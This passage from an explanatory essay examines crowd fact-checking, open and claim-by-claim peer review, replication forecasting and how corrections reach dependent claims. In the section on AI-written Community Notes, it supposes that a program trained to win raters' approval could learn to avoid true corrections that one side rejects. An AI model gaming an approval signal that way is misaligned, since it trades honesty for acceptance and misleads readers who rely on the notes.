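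The notes that X shows seem to be mostly correct. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the scheme for X, cite this figure in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Vaccines have plenty of official sources, so notes on subjects with fewer, such as a politician's motives, may be less reliable.

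Missed errors are the greater problem. About 11.5% of proposed notes get enough agreement for X to show them, according to research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). Many of the others fail because too few people look at them. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten.

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that 93.1% of the false claims it studied about the US midterm elections on X had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, used a broader sample, the posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, 20.5% of these posts had a note. Election claims may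 get fewer notes because they divide the raters who must agree before a note appears.

Notes also arrive late. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites an average delay of more than 24 hours. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found a median wait of about six hours among notes with a verdict. Both figures can be right, since a few very slow notes can raise the average far above the median, and the scheme may have become faster. But even six hours is late, because a viral post usually gets most of its views in the first hours.

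### Do notes stop false posts from spreading?

Wojcik and colleagues report that in an experiment at Twitter, people shown notes under posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share those posts than people from whom Twitter withheld the notes. Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence of how notes affect the readers who see them. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 and estimated that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

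Other results look contradictory. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein et al., 2025) mentions one team that first found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but found no effect on engagement in a later analysis.

Delay could explain part of this. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before its note appears, and the note then reduces the rest by 46%, total reposts fall by only about 9%. A note can therefore be effective among the people who see it and still do little to reduce the post's overall spread.

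### How much the crowd owes to professionals

Community Notes contributors often use the work of professional fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues found that when a post repeated an already documented falsehood, the note was twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Insights from a Comparative Study on the Variety, Velocity, Veracity, and Viability*, compared a Taiwanese fact-checking community with two professional sites. The community was faster, but it tended to build on professional work on common topics.

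The crowd's notes are partly a way of attaching professional findings to the right post, so studies that treat crowds and professionals as rivals are slightly misleading. If a platform stops funding fact-checkers, its notes may get worse too.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes, but people still rate them. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that over the next seven months X showed 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human-written ones. Among notes with enough ratings for a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI-written notes and 68.5% of the human-written ones.

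By June 2026, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, according to Miller and colleagues. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings. On 42% of the posts with an approved note, no human had proposed a note, so the program probably added coverage instead of just replacing volunteers. The number of notes shown each day rose 86% in about a year.

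However, the Community Writer's success rate measures raters' approval of its notes. X trained it on past ratings, and it discards drafts that it predicts raters will reject. It can also delete a published note based on as few as three ratings. These methods save volunteers' time, and a note that people of opposing views approve is more likely to be accurate. But a program trained to win approval could also learn to avoid true corrections that one side won't accept. When one program writes half of the notes, its recurring errors and omissions affect that entire half.

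One of the program's checks would have been useful against footnotes like Zhemao's on Wikipedia. For posts with pictures or video, it compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites, and drops the note if they don't match.

### Meta's version

Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and introduced Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. By September 2026, Community Notes had 1.4 million contributors and had published more than 50,000 notes, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. In the European Union, where Meta still worked with fact-checkers, its labels covered about 49 million pieces of content in 2025.

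After fact-checkers examine a claim, Meta's software copies their label to other posts that make the same claim, which is how the total reached 49 million. A note covers only one post, so someone has to write a new note for every copy and get it past the raters again. If a hundred people in a town reposted the asthma claim, their posts would need a hundred notes.

Piecemeal review is much more efficient when a finding is attached to the claim rather than to the place where somebody made it. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) examines whether platforms could reuse notes in this way. Notes are harder to reuse than professional fact-checks because they are short and follow no fixed structure. Software could also mistake two similar claims for the same one, and a single correct finding would then produce false alarms on many posts.

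Meta told Mantzarlis that Community Notes now appear on twice as many US posts per day as fact-checks used to. But they go to different posts, and only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked had a note. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis later collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms. A quarter concerned US politics, and many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

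Outsiders can't yet study Meta's scheme as thoroughly as X's, because Meta publishes neither the ratings nor the notes that failed. It has begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, has urged it to keep professional fact-checkers alongside the notes (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

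### Asking several questions about one claim

Another way to divide the work is to split the judgement, as Soprano and colleagues (2021) did by having crowds rate separate dimensions of truthfulness. Wojcik and colleagues reported that, with a little instruction, people could tell apart qualities such as neutrality, comprehensibility and completeness. A completeness rating is particularly useful because it can record that a statement is correct but leaves out something important.

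Extra questions add little if people answer them all the same way. Allen and colleagues asked about seven aspects of accuracy, and the average correlation between answers to any two questions was about 0.77 (calculated from their reported reliability of 0.96). Their readers seem to have based all seven answers on a single impression of each headline.

In an April 2022 Twitter survey, Wojcik and colleagues found a better reason to ask narrow questions. They asked people whether a tweet was accurate and, separately, whether they agreed with a one-sentence summary of its main claim. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the claim, but the note had no significant effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. The researchers suspect that many people accepted that the claim was wrong but still thought the tweet expressed a larger truth. If they had asked only about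 the whole tweet, they would have concluded that notes don't work.

None of these experiments gave one crowd a complicated claim and another crowd its sub-claims. Neutrality and completeness are qualities of a single statement, whereas the campaigners' three sub-claims are separate statements that could each be false. The studies support asking people precise questions, but they can't show whether a crowd would judge the asthma claim better if someone first split it into sub-claims.

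### True posts that mislead

Suppose asthma admissions fell in 20 of the 52 weeks after the council closed the high street and rose in the other 32. Campaigners for the closure post only about the 20 weeks when admissions fell. Every post is true, and a fact-checker who examines any one of them has to say so. But somebody who follows the campaigners sees 20 falls and no rises, and concludes that the closure is working.

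Community Notes can partly address this, because contributors may add context to true posts. But someone would have to write the same note 20 times and persuade raters each time that it was needed. In R Street Institute's data, raters criticized AI-written notes most often for being unnecessary. Nobody rates the 20 posts as a set, and the claim that matters, that the closure is working, may not appear in any of them.

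### Which claims get checked

In most of these schemes, no editor makes sure that somebody checks the important claims. Early Birdwatch contributors tended to rate posts by people on the other political side. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites evidence that notes cluster on topics that are easier to check. Even Allen and colleagues had to leave out 299 of the 796 articles Facebook sent them because neither the headline nor the opening made a factual claim, though those articles could still have misled people.

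Professional fact-checkers also choose which claims to check. If each of the 749 matches between Snopes and PolitiFact involved one article from each site, only about 7% of the articles covered a claim that both had checked. Two sites can agree on almost every claim they both check and still give readers very different ideas about which politicians say false things.

Selective checking can also make unchecked claims look more credible than they are. Allen and colleagues warn of an "implied truth effect", in which people used to seeing warnings infer that a claim without one has been verified. On X, that inference would usually be a mistake, since about four in five of the posts that AFP fact-checked had no note.

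## Does open or claim-by-claim review of research catch more errors?

A false post on X can go unchecked because nobody chose to look at it. Journals partly prevent this, since an editor finds reviewers for every paper that seems worth considering. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) argue that academics would do better without editors choosing the reviewers. They want authors to post papers online, as many mathematicians and physicists already do, and let anyone who is interested review them in public.

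### The case for a crowd

The argument for open review is that it would give each paper more reviewers on average, and that more reviewers judge papers better than fewer do. The second claim is based on Condorcet's jury theorem. Two of the theorem's assumptions are that researchers broadly share a standard of quality and that they can recognise it more often than chance. Arvan and colleagues say that anyone who trusts journals already accepts both, because journals make sense only if both are true.

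They also adapt the theorem to reviewers who give scores instead of votes. Suppose the scores for a paper vary independently around its true quality, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ scores then has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the average of twelve scores is typically half as far from the truth as the average of three. In another version, reviewers can disagree about which qualities matter, and their biases still cancel out as long as they aren't all in the same direction.

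If three journals reject a paper in turn, each on the advice of two reviewers, each editor sees only two of the six reports. If the reports were posted online, every reader could see all six without anyone doing extra work.

With so few reviewers, though, the benefit is small, and a slight drop in each reviewer's accuracy can cancel it. If each reviewer is right about a paper 65% of the time, going from three reviewers to five raises the majority's accuracy only from 72% to 76%. If the five are each right only 62% of the time, their majority is no more accurate than that of three reviewers who are each right 65% of the time.

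Arvan and colleagues reply that there is no clear evidence that editors pick better-than-average reviewers. They cite the low agreement among journal reviewers and an experiment that resubmitted 12 psychology articles to the journals that had already published them. Nine got past the first check, and the journals rejected eight of those, in many cases for serious flaws in method, without noticing that they had published them before. The experiment doesn't show that self-selected readers would have judged the articles any better, and Arvan and colleagues know of no study that measures how reliable such readers are.

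Public reviewing also makes it easier for people to copy one another or organise, as the Telegram subscribers apparently did with Community Notes. Arvan and colleagues propose publishing two average scores for each paper, one from all reviewers and one from specialists endorsed by their peers. A large gap between the two would suggest that a group had organised to sway the overall score, or that the specialists shared a blind spot.

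### Who turns up to comment

All this depends on people reviewing papers without being asked. Arvan and colleagues admit that the evidence that they will is anecdotal. Their examples include a "theory of everything" that a physicist without an academic post put online in 2007 and a 500-page attempt to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Experts discussed both at length, but both made extraordinary claims, so they are weak evidence of how much attention an ordinary paper would get.

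In a 2006 trial, Nature invited public comments on submissions while its usual reviewers read them. Authors entered 71 papers, about 5% of those eligible. Thirty-three received no comments, and eight received 49 of the 92 technical comments. Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues later examined more than 50,000 biology and medicine preprints from 2020 and found that only about 7% had a comment on the site that hosted them. Some discussion happens elsewhere, and readers might comment more if they knew that no journal would check the paper later. Still, these low rates are a bad sign for a system that relies on volunteers.

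Uneven attention can make review less accurate even if the average number of reviews per paper rises. Suppose ten papers each have three reviewers who are right 65% of the time, so the majority is right about 72% of the papers. If two exciting papers instead get 21 reviewers each and the other eight get one each, the average rises from three reviewers to five, but the share of correct verdicts falls to 70%. Accuracy rises by about 20 percentage points on each of the two exciting papers but drops by about seven points on each of the other eight. *Journal tries crowdsourcing peer reviews, sees excellent results* (2017) similarly argues that nobody comments on a dull paper after publication, so review beforehand is the only time its author can count on a reader.

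Sorting papers by quality is also a different task from finding errors. A majority vote will miss a flaw that few reviewers notice, but if reviewers can read one another's comments, one who spots it can tell the rest. If 5% of reviewers would notice the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three independent reviewers and over 99% with a hundred, provided they all read the paper.

### A hundred chemists in one forum

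The chemistry journal Synlett tried something close to this. Its editor-in-chief, Benjamin List, and his graduate student Denis Höfler recruited about 100 referees and set up a private online forum. With the authors' permission, they posted ten submitted papers, and the referees commented anonymously on the papers and on one another's comments. Each paper also went through ordinary review for comparison.

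In *Crowd-based peer review can be good and fast*, Benjamin List reports that a crowd of reviewers, given 72 hours for each paper, provided more comprehensive feedback than the usual reviewers and took days instead of months. The journal then let authors choose either kind of review or, for a time, both at once. In an editorial, List called crowd review much faster and its quality "by no means inferior".

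The speed is easy to believe, but the evidence on quality is weak. Authors and editors compared the two sets of comments by impression, and the editors had designed the new system. Nobody planted errors or counted how many real ones each group found, and more comments don't necessarily mean more errors caught. A better test would give both groups papers with the same planted errors, as the BMJ's researchers did with ordinary reviewers.

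The trial also differed from the open crowd review that Arvan and colleagues propose. Its editors chose the referees and showed them a few papers at a time, which avoided most of the attention problem. The trial is therefore better evidence for letting a large panel of experts talk to one another than for letting anyone review any paper.

### Looking for errors in published papers

PubPeer, a website that opened in 2012, lets people comment on published papers, anonymously if they wish. José Luis Ortega classified about 40,000 of its posts and found that more than two-thirds reported some kind of misconduct, mostly manipulated images. Image problems are well suited to review by a crowd because anyone can see that two pictures match when a commenter puts them side by side, whereas it is harder to show strangers that an inference is faulty.

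Commenters on PubPeer have caught many real errors, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from their comments, because a paper without comments may be sound or may not have been checked. Comments can also be false alarms, and the site doesn't rule on whether they are correct.

Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who is exceptionally good at spotting duplicated images, checked the pictures in 20,621 published biomedical papers, and two colleagues reviewed the problems she found. In 2016 they reported that 3.8% of the papers had problematic figures. A specialist looking at one component had therefore caught errors that the journals' normal process missed. This is some of the best evidence for piecemeal review, although it doesn't show how an ordinary reviewer would have done if asked to check only the images.

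The ERROR project pays people to look for less visible mistakes in highly cited papers, mainly in psychology. Malte Elson of the University of Bern, Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan launched it in February 2024. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers check a paper's code, statistical analyses and citations, and that the team planned 100 reviews over four years. Reviewers and authors can both earn bonuses. Horizons' *Mistakes for sale* (2024) reports that the project had a starting budget of 250,000 Swiss francs and that authors receive 250 francs for taking part. If that budget had to cover all 100 reviews, it would allow 2,500 francs per review.

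Under the ERROR scheme, reviewers earn more for serious errors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, so somebody else has to judge how serious each error is. A commenter on *The ERROR project*, a blog post about the scheme, predicted that authors would plant mistakes and split the reward with a friend. This is less realistic, because the paper would first have to become highly cited, making it a slow way to earn money.

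Unlike the Synlett trial, ERROR records the mistakes its reviewers find. But The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* notes that authors must agree to take part, and careless authors may be less willing, so ERROR's results can't show how common errors are in psychology as a whole. ERROR also has no comparison group and no list of known errors to check its reviewers against. If two people checked some papers separately, Pólya's method would give a rough estimate of how many errors they miss.

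### Publishing a single claim

Another approach is to make the claim itself the thing that authors submit. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* describes a special issue of the journal Data Science in which each submission expressed one claim from an existing paper in formal logic. Authors filled in five slots. The middle column below is a real submission, and the last shows how the campaigners might enter their first sub-claim:

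| Slot | Submission on epilepsy | High-street sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Context | humans | high streets |
| Subject | mutation in the gene STX1B | closure to cars |
| Qualifier | frequently | generally |
| Relation | co-occurs with | inhibits |
| Object | epilepsy | traffic |

"Generally" is defined here as "in at least 90% of cases", so the campaigners would be claiming that at least nine out of ten high-street closures reduce traffic on the street. That is far more than they need to claim. By filling in the slots, they would see that they had to narrow the context to their own town.

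Authors published each claim as a nanopublication, along with definitions of any new terms. Other participants reviewed it under their own names, attaching each comment to a particular slot or definition. The authors replied and published a revised version, and the editors then issued a decision. Every comment, reply and decision was a separate nanopublication linked to the others, so readers could trace how each objection had changed the claim.

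Twenty people answered the call for papers, and 18 of them produced 15 submissions, all of which the editors accepted. Each claim received almost eight review comments on average, and each newly defined term received about three.

This tested whether the process would work and whether participants could manage it, and mostly they could. But the organisers had invited people who already knew the technology, and had run 24 support sessions. The reviewers also had to judge whether the logic expressed the original claim, which is different from judging whether the claim was true. For example, one submission says that the relative size of the neocortex, part of the brain, never affects the size of a social group. Reviewers could approve that as an accurate translation without believing it.

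The study therefore doesn't count how many scientific errors were caught. Reviewing definitions separately could still prevent errors that come from using one word in two senses. If the campaigners had to define "pollution" once for the whole argument, the chemist and the epidemiologist would be less likely to approve claims about two different pollutants.

In an earlier test of their Linkflows model, Bucur and colleagues divided ordinary reviews of 35 computer-science papers into 421 comments. Of these, 44% concerned a paragraph or something smaller, 27% a section and 29% the whole paper. Reviewers could therefore attach most comments to a particular part, but a system that accepted only those would lose more than a quarter of all comments, possibly including the most important.

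The three researchers also labelled 450 comments independently. They agreed well about whether a comment concerned spelling, style or content (a kappa of 0.68). When they rated from 1 to 5 how much each comment mattered to the paper's quality, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.03), partly because the numbers had no precise definitions. This would make it difficult for software to combine such comments into a verdict, and an editor who added up the scores would mostly be measuring how different people use a five-point scale.

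### Publishing a study in stages

Octopus, a British platform that opened in 2022, lets authors publish each stage of research as a separate item linked to an earlier one. The stages are research problem, hypothesis, method, results, analysis, interpretation and practical application. Reviews are publications too, so reviewers get credit for them. Different teams can attach competing analyses to the same results.

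The timing of review could matter more than splitting the work into smaller pieces. The campaigners could publish their plan for counting cars before the count began, and a parent could point out that the dates fell in a school holiday while there was still time to change them. In ordinary review, the referee sees the method only after the authors have spent their money. Separating the interpretation from the results also makes it easier for reviewers to question whether the results support it.

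However, Octopus's stages don't match sub-claims exactly. A single item labelled "results" could contain the traffic counts, the pollution readings and the hospital records. Octopus also relies on readers to choose what to review, so it has the same attention problem as other open systems. The design is promising, but there doesn't seem to be a published trial comparing how many errors its reviewers and journal reviewers catch.

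### Forecasting whether a claim will replicate

The largest study of claim-by-claim judgement had a better way to check whether the judgements were right. In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA started SCORE, a programme to assess the credibility of published research in the social and behavioural sciences. Its researchers took claims from 3,900 papers in 62 journals and asked people to forecast which would replicate, meaning that a new study with different data would find the same result. The researchers then carried out some of the replications.

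One of the forecasting teams, repliCATS, used a procedure that Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group reads the claim and the whole paper, then privately gives a best estimate of the probability that the claim will replicate, with a lower and an upper bound.
2. The members see one another's estimates and reasons, and discuss them.
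3. Each member privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. Software combines these into one probability, so the group never has to agree.

This order is sensible because people commit to a judgment before hearing from anyone else but can still learn from a member who has noticed something. Groups usually had four to seven members and, in workshops, took less than half an hour per claim on average. Together, the groups assessed 3,000 claims in the first 18 months. Another team, Replication Markets, let participants trade assets whose value depended on the outcomes, and interpreted the prices as probabilities.

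### How often the forecasts were right

A forecast counts as correct if it was above 50% for a claim that replicated or below 50% for one that didn't. The main results are:

| Study | Replications | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| First repliCATS test | 25 | 84% |
| COVID-19 preprints, experienced participants | 29 | 61% |
| COVID-19 preprints, beginners | 29 | 69% |
| SCORE, repliCATS | 37 | 68% |
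| SCORE, Replication Markets | 37 | 73% |

The 84% figure is probably too high. Fraser and colleagues warn that the replication results were already public and that some participants may have known them. In addition, most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) avoided the first problem by using new replications. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so predicting success every time would have been right 66% of the time. Beginners were only slightly more accurate than that, and experienced participants were less accurate. Experience at evaluating research made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, which gives Arvan and colleagues some support.

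*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports the most recent figures. Both methods ranked a claim that replicated above one that didn't about 76% of the time. With only 37 replications, a score of 68% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 80%, so these results can't show which method is better.

Other reports give higher numbers than the table. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives 76% and 78% for the two methods, but those figures come from the best-performing measure, while the table uses medians. Choosing the best after seeing the results makes a method look better than it is, as it did in Ought's experiment. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across a larger set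 of 132 replications.

These forecasts are informative. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers in the wider programme replicated. If half of all claims replicate, and groups are right 68% of the time both about claims that replicate and about claims that don't, then 68% of the claims they expect to fail will fail, compared with 50% of claims chosen at random. That would help a funder decide what to replicate first, but a forecast of failure would be a poor reason to reject a paper. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found only suggestive evidence that forecasts matched outcomes, and similarly concludes that running a replication provides much more information than forecasting its result.

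*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes that journals adopt the repliCATS procedure for their own reviews. The SCORE results can't show whether this would improve peer review, because no group of ordinary journal reviewers judged the same claims. Every participant also had the whole paper, so the forecasts aren't evidence of how well people judge claims when they see only part of a paper.

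### What a replication doesn't check

A replication can fail even if the original paper has no error, because the new study may have missed a real effect or differed from the first in some way that mattered. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 ways of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

SCORE also had researchers recheck the original data, which is closer to what ERROR does. According to the Center for Open Science, the researchers could obtain data for only 24% of 600 papers. They repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same answer for 74% of them, or 91% when both data and code had been shared. In a test of 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper each chose their own reasonable way to analyse the data, and 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion.

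Passing one of these checks is a poor predictor of passing the others. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations of only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three kinds of result, although the way the team selected papers probably distorted one of these correlations. This is a good reason to record the results separately instead of combining them into a single credibility score.

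None of the three checks covers the whole argument, either. Fraser and colleagues point out that a finding can be highly replicable and still be a poor test of the hypothesis it is supposed to support. If another team repeated the campaigners' traffic counts, with the closure again falling in the school holidays, they would probably find the same fall in traffic. The result would replicate, but the inference from the counts to sub-claim 1 would be just as faulty.

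## Do corrections reach the claims built on a faulty one?

If the engineer finds that the campaigners counted cars during a school holiday, the council can disregard the counts. But by then a neighbouring council may have quoted the fall in traffic in its own transport plan, and a charity may have quoted that plan. A truth maintenance system would follow those links automatically. In research, someone usually has to notice the correction and work out what else it affects.

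Medicine is a good place to measure how often that happens, because outsiders can trace how its claims depend on one another. Researchers run trials, reviewers pool the results in meta-analyses, and panels of doctors use those to write treatment guidelines.

### From retracted trials to treatment guidelines

Journals retract a paper when they no longer consider it reliable, usually because of error or misconduct. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 reviews that had pooled results from these trials with those of others. The reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses. The researchers reproduced 3,902 of the original results, then recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

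| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five results therefore kept both their direction and their significance. Retracted trials typically made up only a sixth of the trials in a meta-analysis, so most results were also supported by other trials. Meta-analyses with fewer trials were more fragile. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with ten trials as with twenty or more.

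Some of these changes would probably have happened whichever trials the researchers removed. Removing a sound trial also leaves less data, which can make a statistically significant result non-significant, and Xu and colleagues didn't remove any sound trials for comparison.

The 3.9% represents 218 meta-analyses, but 205 of the original 4,095 contained only retracted trials. The researchers appear to have counted these 205 as changing in both respects, because removing the trials left no evidence. If so, most of the 218 results lost their support, and few reversed. In Pollock's terms, the retractions undercut most of these conclusions without rebutting them. This is still serious for a patient whose doctor relied on one of them.

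The 218 results came from 68 reviews, and 157 guidelines and similar documents used evidence from those reviews. But a guideline can cite a review without relying on the part that changed. In one review of drugs for nausea after surgery, a clear difference between two drugs disappeared after 16 of 19 trials were removed. A 2014 guideline cited the review but didn't use that comparison.

A 2019 fertility guideline is a more worrying example. It advised against one type of drug because it was no better than the usual one, drawing on a review that included a retracted trial. Without that trial, the pooled results showed a small but significant difference in how many egg follicles developed. The advice may still be right, since more follicles don't necessarily mean more pregnancies, but the panel would have needed a different argument for it.

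So the number of guidelines whose advice should change is probably well below 157. But Xu and colleagues searched only for English-language guidelines that used the 68 worst-affected reviews, so they will have missed some.

In 38% of cases, the review came out after a journal had retracted at least one of its trials, so the reviewers could have found the problem with a search. The other reviews needed correcting afterwards, but *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites research showing that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

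### Citing a paper after its retraction

Authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited a biomedical paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

Citations mention a retraction much more often when the paper is notorious. In 2010 the Lancet fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, and 72% of citations of it from 2011 to 2018 mentioned the retraction. Corrections do reach people when they make the news, but a correction to the campaigners' traffic counts wouldn't make the news.

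Citing a retracted paper without mentioning its retraction does not always do harm, because authors sometimes cite a paper only as background. Information from a retracted paper can also spread without any citation of it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of papers that repeated one retracted paper's methods or results after its retraction. Among 161 later citations of those papers, 23 relied on the retracted information without citing the retracted paper. Checking the citing papers' reference lists for retractions would not have revealed this problem.

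It is less clear whether retraction reduces citations. Hsiao and Schneider mention a comparison of 250 retracted articles, 96% of which had fewer citations after retraction than in an equal period before it. But citations of most papers eventually decline anyway. A 2026 preprint accounted for this by comparing flagged and unflagged trials by one nutrition researcher. Of the 172 trials, 70 had no retraction or other warning. Citations of both groups peaked at about the same age and then fell at a similar rate, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*.

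The delay may explain this result. The warnings appeared an average of five years after publication, roughly when citations peaked, so other authors had already built the trials into their work. Jodi Schneider told Retraction Watch that she wasn't convinced the finding would apply to other researchers' papers.

### Misquoted sources

A citation can also mislead when the source is sound. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in medical papers with their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements were wrong, including 8.0% that were seriously wrong. One paper, for example, made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the condition. A minor error might be "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in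 40 patients.

The rate has not improved since the 1980s. It varies widely between studies, so the averages are only a rough guide to any particular journal, but *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* found a similar rate of 14.5% using a different method.

These errors accumulate when authors quote one another. If five papers in a row each quote the one before, and each has an independent 8% chance of seriously misrepresenting it, there is a 34% chance that at least one does.

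Baethge and Jergas also found that 5.3% of citations were second-hand, for instance citing a review for a figure instead of the study that produced it. If a journal retracts that study, an author who cited only the review has no direct link to it and may never find out.

Checking a citation is well suited to piecemeal review because a reviewer needs only the statement and the source. In the seven studies that reported agreement between raters, the average kappa was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for journal reviewers' recommendations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people check citations much more consistently than they judge whole papers.

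### How a belief gains authority

Accurate citations can still mislead if authors choose them selectively. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. His map of every English-language paper he could find on this belief in PubMed contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

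Greenberg found three kinds of distortion. Authors neglected papers that weakened the belief, and 94% of citations of original data went to papers that supported it. Reviews and other papers without relevant data repeated the belief, which made the literature supporting it look much larger. Some authors also cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact.

He counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the belief. The number is large because chains multiply. If ten reports each cite the same five articles, and all five cite one traffic count, 50 chains lead back to that one count.

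This shows that the belief was more widely accepted than the evidence justified, though it doesn't prove the belief false. Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, papers that found harm to human health were 1.5 times as likely to attract citations as papers that didn't. A reviewer who checked each reference separately would miss this bias because the omitted papers aren't in the reference list.

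### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a report with a serious mistake in its chapter on Asia. The IPCC rated the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high", then predicted in the next sentence that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two forecasts contradict each other, and the glaciers' actual area was about 33,000 square kilometres.

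The second sentence goes back to a paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the date as 2350. In 1999 an Indian magazine, Down to Earth, printed it as 2035. The IPCC's authors cited a report by the conservation group WWF, but Yale Climate Connections (2010) argues convincingly that they copied the magazine. In its table of glaciers, the magazine divided one glacier's retreat by 21 years instead of 121, and the IPCC's table repeats the mistake. The WWF report has the correct figure.

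Reviewers had noticed several of the problems before publication. The IPCC published their comments with the authors' replies, so it is possible to see what became of each one:

| Reviewer's point | Authors' reply | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The glaciers can't both disappear and still cover 100,000 km² | "Missed to clarify this one" | Unchanged |
| A table of Himalayan glaciers can't show that they are retreating faster than glaciers elsewhere | "Revised the section" | Unchanged |
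| Some western Himalayan glaciers may be growing | Couldn't get the suggested papers, but would consider them | Unchanged |
| The section has only one reference | "More references added" | Two more references, including the wrong one to WWF |

For eight comments on this section, the authors replied that they had revised the text, but in five cases it stayed the same. The reviewers had done much of their job in piecemeal review. The process failed afterwards because nobody with the power to delay the chapter made sure that the authors had dealt with the objections.

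The IPCC had appointed review editors for that purpose. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments*, an independent review of the IPCC's procedures, concluded that authors "do not always do an adequate job of revising the text" and that review editors don't always demand an explanation. It recommended that editors pick out the most important comments and require detailed replies to them. The chapter on Asia alone had received 1,553 comments over two drafts. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review, suspected that the authors were overwhelmed, though he told Scientific American that this was just his inference.

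One objection did succeed, but only in one place. A draft of the report's summary for policymakers also contained the forecast about shrinking glaciers, and the Indian government asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The Hindu reported that they deleted it from the summary but left the more drastic version in the chapter. A record of which passages depended on the same source would have led them to the chapter's version.

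The report's main findings did not depend on the 2035 date. According to The Hindu, the IPCC admitted in January 2010 that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" but called its broader conclusion, that widespread loss of glaciers and snow would reduce water supplies, "robust". The IPCC was defending itself, but it was right, because the final summary didn't contain the date and a different volume of the report had detailed evidence on melting glaciers. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* found that this was still the only substantial mistake identified in the 938-page volume, although critics had also found smaller ones, such as an exaggerated figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level.

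The report's main conclusions didn't depend on the paragraph the IPCC withdrew. People who rejected the whole report because of it were applying the weakest-link rule to conclusions that had many independent lines of support. But the correction was poorly linked to the mistake. Shortly after the withdrawal, readers could still download that section without any warning.

### Sources that cite each other

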